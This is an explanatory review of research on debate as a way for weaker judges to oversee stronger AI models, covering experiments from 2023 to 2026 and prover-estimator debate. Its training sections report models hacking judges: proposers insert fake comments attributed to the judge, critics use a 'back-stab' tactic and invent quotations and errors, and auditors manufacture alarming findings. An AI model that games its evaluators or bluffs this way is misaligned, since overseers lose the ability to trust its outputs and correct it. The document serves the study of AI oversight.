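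One possible defence was for Bob to test whether Alice can answer such questions. If her case depends on finding the factors of large numbers, he can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of her to factor the result, which she probably can't do unless she can factor large numbers. But for some problems, including the puzzles behind proof-of-work systems, nobody knows how to prepare a question together with its answer. A reader also asked why the copy couldn't just say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the test question were known to be about as hard as the real one, and that "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through". Prover-estimator debate, a different approach to the same problem, followed in 2025.

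The theorems also take human judgement as correct by definition. They allow for random disagreement, but if most people misjudge a certain kind of study, the protocol accepts their verdict as true, and a debater can win by building a case from such studies. The DeepMind team listed this as an open problem, along with the assumption that models can accurately predict human judgements on any question.

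## Language models debating before weaker judges, 2024–2026

The 2023 theorems assume that honest debaters can do the whole task and that the judge is right about the one step she checks. Language models meet neither assumption, but by late 2023 they could argue well enough for researchers to measure how much this matters. The simplest experiments use existing models as debaters, without further training, and judges who usually know less or are less capable than the debaters.

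### Sixteen drafts of every speech

Akbir Khan of University College London led *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a model for later experiments. His co-authors included Samuel Bowman and other researchers at Anthropic, but none of debate's originators. Khan and colleagues kept the NYU group's design, with questions about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater argued for an assigned answer in three speeches of up to 150 words, and software marked which quotations were genuine. A lone consultant had 300 words per speech.

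The NYU group had found GPT-4 a poor debater, so Khan and colleagues looked for ways to make models more persuasive. The most effective was best-of-N selection. For each speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a model that had not seen the story picked the one that seemed most likely to convince a judge. Because this selected for winning and never used the correct answer, it is a rough stand-in for training.

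| What the judge had | Model judge right | Human judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | About 89% or more |

These figures are dated, since GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, but the trend behind them has lasted better. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, a measure of strength based on wins and losses that is also used in chess. The more persuasive a debater was, the bigger its advantage when arguing for the correct answer. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other, but less accurate when a consultant was more persuasive. The debate results matched the hope behind the 2018 proposal, that developers could reward debaters for winning and accuracy would follow.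 The paper won a Best Paper award at ICML in 2024.

The comparison with consultancy probably overstates debate's advantage. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael pointed out that the model judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that sides with 94% of honest consultants and 86% of dishonest ones will be right 54% of the time, as in the table. Much of the 22-point gap could therefore come from this one judge siding with consultants too often. The gap was ten points among human judges, who did so less often.

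It's also unclear how much the arguing contributed. Khan and colleagues' model judge was more accurate when it saw only the quotations than when it saw the arguments too. It was less accurate with arguments alone. The arguments seem to have helped the liar more than the honest side. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and human judges gained nothing from being able to question the debaters. Debaters seem to have helped judges more by finding revealing quotations, much like the revealing pixels in the 2018 digit experiment, than by refuting lies.

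Khan and colleagues accept that their result depends on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. The debaters had also been trained to be honest and helpful, and they sometimes conceded when assigned a wrong answer, which a model trying to deceive its judge presumably would not do. The team reduced this problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answers.

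In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small course project, Fleming reproduced debate's advantage on short stories without selecting for persuasiveness, so such selection may not be essential to the basic result.

### The same contest with nothing hidden

A judge who can't read a story lacks information, but future supervisors may also lack skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper presented at NeurIPS in 2024, tested both situations on nine sets of questions. The researchers included Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had worked on doubly efficient debate, but not Irving. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were another copy of it and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

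| Type of question | What the judge lacks | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| About a text that only the debaters can read | Information | Better, except for Gemma 7B |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden | Skill or knowledge | A small gain for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and a loss for the other two |
| University-level questions with pictures, with nothing hidden | Nothing, since judge and debaters were the same model | No clear difference |

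Debate outperformed consultancy on both types of text question and on the picture questions. Comparing debate with a judge who has no help is a more demanding test. On the questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, by a margin that would arise by chance about once in 27 tries. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. On the questions with hidden texts, every judge was most accurate when the researchers let it read the text. Michael called the results without hidden texts "a little bit disappointing".

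The gains probably shrank because a judge who can see a whole mathematics problem may already have the right answer, while a judge who hasn't read the story can only guess. Debaters on mathematics problems also have no verified quotations to cite, so the judge must be able to follow their reasoning.

The DeepMind team read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which its strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's case. Irving and colleagues had warned about this failure in 2018. The sample is small and includes only debates the judge got wrong, so it can't show how common the problem is.

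The DeepMind researchers also suggest a more hopeful explanation. Developers train models on huge numbers of direct questions but probably on few debates, so a model may answer questions well but judge debates badly from lack of practice. If so, some training as a judge might restore debate's advantage.

As in Khan's study, stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was small, and it was clearest when there was a text hidden from the judge. Picking the best of four drafts made debaters more persuasive without making judges significantly more accurate. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. The team considered both results mildly bad signs for debate as a training method, though trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds better.

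### Assigned and chosen sides

Khan's team assigned the sides, as the NYU group had done, so one debater was always arguing for the right answer. This design tests whether a judge can tell a true answer from a false one when debaters argue for both, but not what happens when a model sincerely prefers a wrong answer.

The DeepMind team studied this with what it called open debate, in which one debater argues for its own choice and the other has to oppose it. In open consultancy, an idea from the safety researcher Fabien Roger, a single model argues for its own choice. The team selected existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched what the model said when asked directly, instead of running new ones. The model's choice was right for 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with pictures.

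In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the model whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also a few more of its right ones. Because the model was usually right, open debate could make judges less accurate overall, as it did on the hidden-text questions.

This doesn't necessarily make open debate worse for training. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge sides with the model 90% of the time whether the model is right or wrong, so the judge is right 77% of the time. In open debate, the judge sides with the model 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, so the judge is right 75% of the time. The consultancy judge is slightly more accurate, but its verdicts would reward right and wrong answers equally often. The debate judge's verdicts would reward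 right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so training on them would push the model to improve.

Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, went further in February 2026 and let every participant choose freely. The judge could also rule that both were right or both were wrong. They used programming tasks and visual puzzles, with GPT-5-mini arguing before GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-8B before Qwen3-4B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, the same in four and better in one. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw the proposed answers without the speeches.

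The worst results came when both debaters were wrong. On the programming tasks, the GPT-5-nano judge handled such cases correctly 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after hearing two consultants who didn't respond to each other. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Experiments with assigned sides can't detect this weakness because one debater is always assigned the correct answer.

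Debate won only once in their experiments, on the visual puzzles, when one proposer faced one critic and each speech was the best of four drafts. Selecting drafts raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. This resembles Khan's trend, though nothing in this task was hidden from the judge. The pattern did not hold in two of the programming comparisons, where selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate.

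### How large a gap oversight can bridge

Most of these experiments used only a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared 13 models as debaters and judges to see how the chance of successful oversight changes with the difference in ability. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten votes for each one it loses.

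Engels and colleagues also rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater. On three of their four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed roughly flat. A more capable dishonest debater also faces a more capable opponent, so it gains little from its extra ability. The team finds this encouraging because it suggests that improving the judge could be enough.

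They then estimated how well a judge could oversee a system 400 points above it. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. Even with the best number of checks, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%.

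That is much higher than in their other three games, where it was between 9.4% and 13.5%. In one of those games, a model looks for malicious code that a stronger model has hidden in a program. But the comparison is misleading because a debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. At a 400-point gap, debate was therefore only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, and the estimate approaches 50% as the gap widens.

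The figure is extrapolated from fitted lines, with only 20 questions from each dataset, and the strongest model in the study was a 2025 version of GPT-4o. It suggests that a large lead in general ability could eliminate the benefit of this simple version of debate, in which the judge reads the transcript and picks a side, but it is not a fixed limit on debate.

### One critique from a better checker

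The most recent of these studies, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), examined when debate helps a weaker judge. It reported results on competitive programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from coloured grids. A proposer writes a solution, a critic reads it and decides whether to agree, and both then argue their positions. The judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

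Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems in June. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. One that accepts everything scores 0.378 if 60.8% of the solutions are correct, although its accuracy is 60.8%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give these scores:

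| Task | Debater and judge | Full debate | Solution and one critique | Solution and consultant's defence | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
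| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate clearly beat consultancy in them. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better with a debate than with a consultant, but only as well as when it read the solution without speeches. The consultant's defence had made this judge less accurate, and debate only restored its accuracy. As the last column shows, debate clearly beat the solution alone in four pairings. This is still a much better result than DeepMind's in 2024, and again nothing was hidden from the judge.

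Where debate helped in the May experiments, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. The gain depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen models on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

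Elasky and colleagues concluded from the five pairings tested in May that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the three successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed after full debates, compared with 31% and 53% in the two unsuccessful ones. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of cases with a consultant, so adding a critic seems to have made it check less.

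Both conditions held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the data can't show whether either alone would be enough. It is also unclear how much the successful judges checked. Their scores were within three points of the critic's own, which would be expected if they were mostly copying it. In the June update, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it caught) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop must occur because critics make their mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping".

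Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings of the May study, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. This is consistent with Khan's and DeepMind's findings that extra rounds added little. A developer labeling answers could therefore save compute by asking for only one critique. These results don't show whether rebuttals would matter in training, where a critic that never faces a reply might learn to invent faults.

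### An objection to the score and the game

In the comments on the post by Elasky and colleagues, a reader they call Julian, apparently Julian Michael of the NYU trials, questioned the choice of macro-F1. The measure gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who says "correct" at random half the time scores 0.50, while one who says it at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, so debate could score higher without helping them find the truth. He asked for the plain accuracy figures.

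Elasky and colleagues accepted that this was a flaw in the preprint and calculated its effect for the larger Qwen models on code. Random judges with the same approval rates as the real ones would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, which accounts for about one point of a 14-point difference. They also reported that debate's advantage remained significant in all five successful pairings under Youden's J, a measure on which every random judge scores zero. In plain accuracy, debate led by about 11 points in both logic pairings, 7.6 on code, and 5.0 and 2.5 on mathematics. The advantage over consultancy is therefore real, but outside the logic puzzles it is smaller than it appears from the headline scores.

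Julian also objected that the game sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer and both debaters can see the critic's private reasoning about which side to take. He granted that open consultancy is in some ways a more realistic baseline, but thought that scalable oversight requires testing debaters who are trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is not adversarial. They had wanted a fair comparison with a consultant who is never forced to lie, and they plan to train models on both their own version and the zero-sum one.

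The objection matters more for safety than the one about scoring, because a critic trained to win might learn to exploit a judge that copies it. These critics had no reason to mislead the judge, so a judge that copied them did well. Another reader pointed out that each judge came from the same family of models as its debaters and might share their blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought this likely and said they would test judges and debaters from different families.

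In the training game they propose, debaters gain or lose when they disagree and get nothing when they agree, except that both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. This penalty is meant to stop a critic from going along with a bad answer. But on a task with no answer key, someone still has to notice that both debaters are wrong, and their judges had done worst in that situation in February.

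## Training models to win debates, 2023–2026

The 2018 proposal described a way to train models, but for five years researchers tested it with people, search programs or models that hadn't been trained to debate. Ansh Radhakrishnan reported the first training runs at Anthropic in autumn 2023. Claude 2, the company's language model at the time, played both debaters, each arguing for a different answer to a question about a story. A judge that couldn't read the story scored each answer. The debater whose answer scored higher received the difference between the scores as its reward, and the other lost the same amount.

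In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan settled for one opening statement from each debater, written without seeing the other's argument. The training could therefore reward debaters for making a good case, but not for refuting their opponent's.

Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones, and picking the best of several drafts made them stronger still. But the judge was not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge as well, giving it the arguments and right answers for 1,586 questions. Its accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge that trained on the same answers without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first had learned something about reading arguments.

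Radhakrishnan thought the models of 2023 were probably too weak to show a link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. He proposed training a judge on questions with known answers, then freezing it and using it on a new kind of task. That would be a more useful test, because developers don't need debate when they already have the answers.

### Four points at New York University

A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did find such a link. The debater, Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate transcripts from the NYU trials with human debaters and from Khan's experiments with GPT-4, then trained by debating itself. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the team had adjusted using human verdicts because the unadjusted version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even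 before the consultant had trained.

They used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method in which a model learns from pairs of outputs. At each of its turns, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each one. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed. For each side of a question, this produced one pair of opening speeches and two pairs of second speeches. The 1,252 questions had two sides each, so each round of training produced 7,512 pairs.

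The standard method records only which speech was better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the rewards for two speeches are r₁ and r₂, the model should learn to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

This is about 80% for rewards of 0.80 and 0.60, but only about 53% for 0.80 and 0.78, so the model learns little from a near tie.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. The same judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater, even though the debater's self-play training never used the right answers. The test had only 433 questions, but the gain was statistically significant. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more convincing, with the judge accepting its answer 50% of the time instead of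 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

To find out why debate did better, the team also let the judge read a consultant for each answer. These figures are averages over all stages of training:

| What the judge read | Judge right |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
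| A debate | 77% |

Judging was nine points more accurate with a debate than with one consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing the case for both answers. At most two came from letting the debaters reply to each other, and the debaters' different training may account for some of that. Debates in which each side gave one speech, with no chance to reply, were as accurate as debates with two speeches each. As in the experiments without training, refutation seems to have contributed very little, although the 2018 proposal depends on it.

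Training with an opponent changed what the models learned. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at the start. The consultant quoted about 70% fewer, although that figure varied a lot, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The team then tried a different judge, GPT-4o. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that suited one judge, while the debaters' methods were more general, though the two judges came from the same company and may share some weaknesses.

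Arnesen's software later became the basis for the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Both of these early training projects assigned the debaters their answers and hid a text from the judge. Developers would want a model to give the right answer itself, but training it this way can make it better at arguing without making it any more likely to do so.

### A critic that condemned everything

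In 2026 a team from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, let the model choose its own answers. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, a critic argued against the solution, and a judge decided whether it was correct. The proposer earned a reward if the judge accepted the solution, and the critic earned one if the judge rejected it. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, played both roles, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged. The team mainly measured how often the proposer was right.

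For comparison, the team trained one proposer on the judge's verdict without a critic and another on the true answers. Accuracy rose in every case. With the weak judge, the proposers trained through debate ended up between the two comparison proposers in accuracy, as the team had hoped.

In the longer version of the game, where each side spoke twice, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In what the team called the "back-stab" strategy, the critic often agreed in its first turn that the solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

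With Qwen3-30B as the judge, debate had little room to help because the model could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. The proposers reached similar accuracy with and without a critic. Here too the judge rejected more correct solutions as training went on, though the change was slower and smaller.

This early result came from one run of each kind, and the team had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. They also hadn't tried an untrained critic, so they couldn't tell whether training the critic had helped.

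The proposer improved even while the judge was rejecting most of its correct solutions, because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each one relative to their average. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, and half of the attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.06, so correct solutions average 0.04 more than that and wrong ones 0.04 less. The proposer still learns to prefer correct solutions, although more slowly and with more noise. It would learn nothing if the critic won every time, because every attempt would then receive the same reward.

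### Simulating training with a pool of drafts

A 100-step run cost the MATS team about $250, and repeating such runs with several settings or larger models quickly becomes expensive. Arcadia Alignment, a new research group that includes one of the team's mentors, looked for a way to compare versions of debate before training anything. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged every combination.

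The researchers could now simulate a player under more or less pressure to win. If a player draws n drafts at random from 50 and keeps the best, the draft ranked k from the bottom is its choice with probability

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

One draw has a 2% chance of producing the top draft, and ten draws have an 18% chance. To simulate a strong critic, the researchers gave more weight to the critiques that most damaged a solution. To simulate a strong proposer, they then gave more weight to the solutions that best survived those critiques.

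They tried this on 28 questions involving programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge scored highest made the proposer less accurate, which is judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this, and critiques also helped with the proofs. On the puzzles, choosing by the judge's score helped even without a critic. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but made results worse on proofs.

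Making the critic stronger did not measurably change the proposer's accuracy. In a follow-up, one of the researchers compared two ways of using additional critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. This result counts somewhat against debate, because it suggests that several independent comments may be about as useful as an opponent trying to win.

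The method could have missed a modest benefit, though, because there were few questions and the estimates became noisier as the simulated critic became stronger. The critics also had to write without thinking first, so they often raised several false objections before they found a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

One program shows what a stronger critique could add. It was meant to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network, but Sonnet had guessed the formula from a single example. For a walk that starts at the middle of three points in a row, the formula gives 6. A weak critique included this case, also gave 6 as the answer, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

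The correct answer is 5, since the walker needs one move to reach one end and then an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critique was correct that the program was wrong, but it contained an arithmetic error. The judge had to answer in a single word and had no room to check either calculation.

Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that choosing among drafts cannot show what a model learns by practising on thousands of problems. In particular, the method cannot uncover a trick that works on the same judge every time.

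### Training with Gemini

Kenton and colleagues carried out the fullest test of debate training so far at Google DeepMind in August 2026. None of debate's originators was on the team. As in the MATS experiment, one model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The model could reason privately before writing. The judge, a weaker Gemini model, did not change during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge could, but soon solved more.

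In each debate, the program picked one turn at random, generated several versions of it and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. The model then learned from the rewards for that turn. About half of the training was on solutions and half on critiques.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on the true answers. They give these peak accuracies on problems that the models had not trained on:

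| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

True answers produced a score of 77.30, compared with 72.63 for the judge's unaided verdicts, a gap of 4.67 points. Debate raised the score to 74.74, recovering 2.11 points, or the reported 45% of the gap.

The percentage of the gap recovered is less certain than the improvement itself, because only one run used true answers, compared with four debate runs and three without a critic. If that one run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The researchers also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak without a critic, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the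 same problem as independent.

Debate kept accuracy near its peak, which is more valuable than the two-point gain. That gain alone would be modest for a method that trains more slowly. Staying near the peak matters most on tasks where developers have no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training.

### What kept the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all of them is 75% accurate but scores 0. One who accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 15 of the wrong ones is only slightly more accurate, at 80%, but scores 0.40. The judge's score fell steadily during training without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer with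 debate.

The proposer without a critic had learned to add fake comments to its solutions, attributed to the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a related failure in models that train on their own verdicts.

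When the game included a critic, the proposer didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solution carefully. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why debate had this effect, or why accuracy levelled off below what true answers could achieve.

A further experiment may help explain why judge hacking is so hard to avoid. Training on only a fifth of the problems greatly reduced the mathematical skill that models could apply to new problems, but had a much smaller effect on their ability to convince the judge. A judge often has the same weakness whatever the problem, while mathematical skills are more specific, so a model may need relatively few examples to learn a trick that it can use everywhere.

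They also weakened the judge by stopping it from thinking before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. A critique then helped less, but adding a rebuttal by the proposer made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. A rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge, which was already reliable. Extra rounds had rarely helped in experiments without training, so this result is some of the better evidence for a longer exchange. However, in the longer exchange the critic invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer replied with accusations and text in capital letters.

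In another test, the proposer was instructed to give a wrong answer. At first it did so, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, since a model might give up a lasting goal of its own less easily than an instruction.

Several simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up hacking, and making the proposer write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the proposer worked no better than using no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic is essential, which seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's result.

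The results may be compatible, because choosing among 50 drafts puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the proposer can learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment itself suggested that a stronger critic might help only after the proposer had learned to exploit the ordinary one. Neither team has settled the question, because one ran only simulations and the other has published few details of its preliminary runs with fixed critics.

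### Why one judge failed and the other held

Critics learned to exploit the judge in both the MATS and DeepMind experiments, but the damage was mostly under control only in DeepMind's. This contrast shows why Carro and colleagues describe judge exploitation as an open challenge.

| | MATS team | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The harder part of a standard set, which the model could mostly solve already | Harder problems, with room to improve |
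| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic in the main experiment |
| Judge's verdicts | Worse as training went on | Stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems is a key difference. The Qwen model had little left to learn from the MATS team's problems, which they suspect is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so the easiest way for it to earn more reward may be to argue that correct solutions are wrong.

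In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked about the harder problems. Its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They now think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The MATS team also blamed the rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the proposer's answer and let the critic speak last.

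The word limit therefore probably had a large effect. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the visible critique and found similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Its private reasoning had no length limit. Separating the effect of the word limit from that of problem difficulty would require running the MATS experiment with the same word limit, or the DeepMind one with easier problems.

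A 150-word limit also prevents a critic from explaining some real errors, and a critic that can't explain an error can't stop the judge from rewarding it. This problem is likely to be worse for a long research report or a large computer program than for a competition mathematics problem with a single final answer.

### Whether the critic has to be honest

Kenton and colleagues wanted their critics to act like determined defence attorneys, but were disappointed by the results. The critics pointed out real mistakes, but they also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that a solution contained "a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In one version of the instructions, the critic was told to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. The reward outweighed this instruction, and by the end of training the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions and behaved much like one told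 to argue against every solution.

They argue that this matters little in itself, because developers would keep only the proposer's answer. The experiments give this some support. The MATS proposer improved despite its critic's false alarms. When Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it invented errors and the judge accepted them, but the proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy. Arcadia Alignment makes the same general point, that a judge can make many mistakes as long as its verdicts favour correct answers on average.

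Debate depends on the judge continuing to favour correct answers, but a critic rewarded only for winning has no incentive to preserve that preference. In the runs without a word limit, the judge stopped favouring correct answers, and developers without an answer key might not have noticed.

Rewarding a model for bluffing is also in tension with using debate to make AI safer. In their account of the project, Kenton and colleagues warn that rewarding small acts of cheating could teach a model that the end justifies the means, and that it might then behave badly in other situations. Their critic and proposer are the same model, so discarding the critic's words after training does not remove whatever the model learned from being rewarded for bluffing. Separate models would avoid this problem but need twice as much memory for their weights. The team has not yet tested whether debate training makes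 a model more or less deceptive outside the game.

An unreliable critic would also be less useful after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could occasionally run the full debate on a finished model's work to catch bad behaviour. People would then need to be able to trust the critic's objections, or at least tell the real ones from the invented ones.

Better rules might make critics more honest. The MATS team suggested penalising critics for objections that the proposer can show are spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, without success. They also trained critics using the true answers. A critic quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, but made slow progress when it had to convince the judge of the right verdict. Identifying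 correct solutions was evidently not the main difficulty. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem outside debate. They trained models to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation on its own, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings. The auditors improved when the judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half of the training cases were models with nothing to find. Including these harmless models was necessary to keep false alarms rare.

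Developers could train a critic on correct solutions in the same way, rewarding it for raising no objections. But Rosu and Wang knew which models were harmless because they had planted the bad behaviour themselves. In mathematics, developers can find solutions they know are correct, but this is much harder for the open-ended work they hope debate will help them supervise.

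## Prover-estimator debate and later theory, 2025–2026

Doubly efficient debate keeps out obfuscated arguments by making Alice write down every step of her case. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, a protocol that lets her expand only the part in dispute, as in the original game. Alice is the prover, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part of her argument is to be true instead of having to find the flaw in it.

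Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a programmer reviewing someone else's code. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading, but can tell which parts are likely to contain one and ask for tests of them.

### A forecaster instead of a critic

The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small opening reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
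2. Alice splits her claim into a few sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives each sub-claim a probability, and a computer works out what these probabilities imply for the claim.
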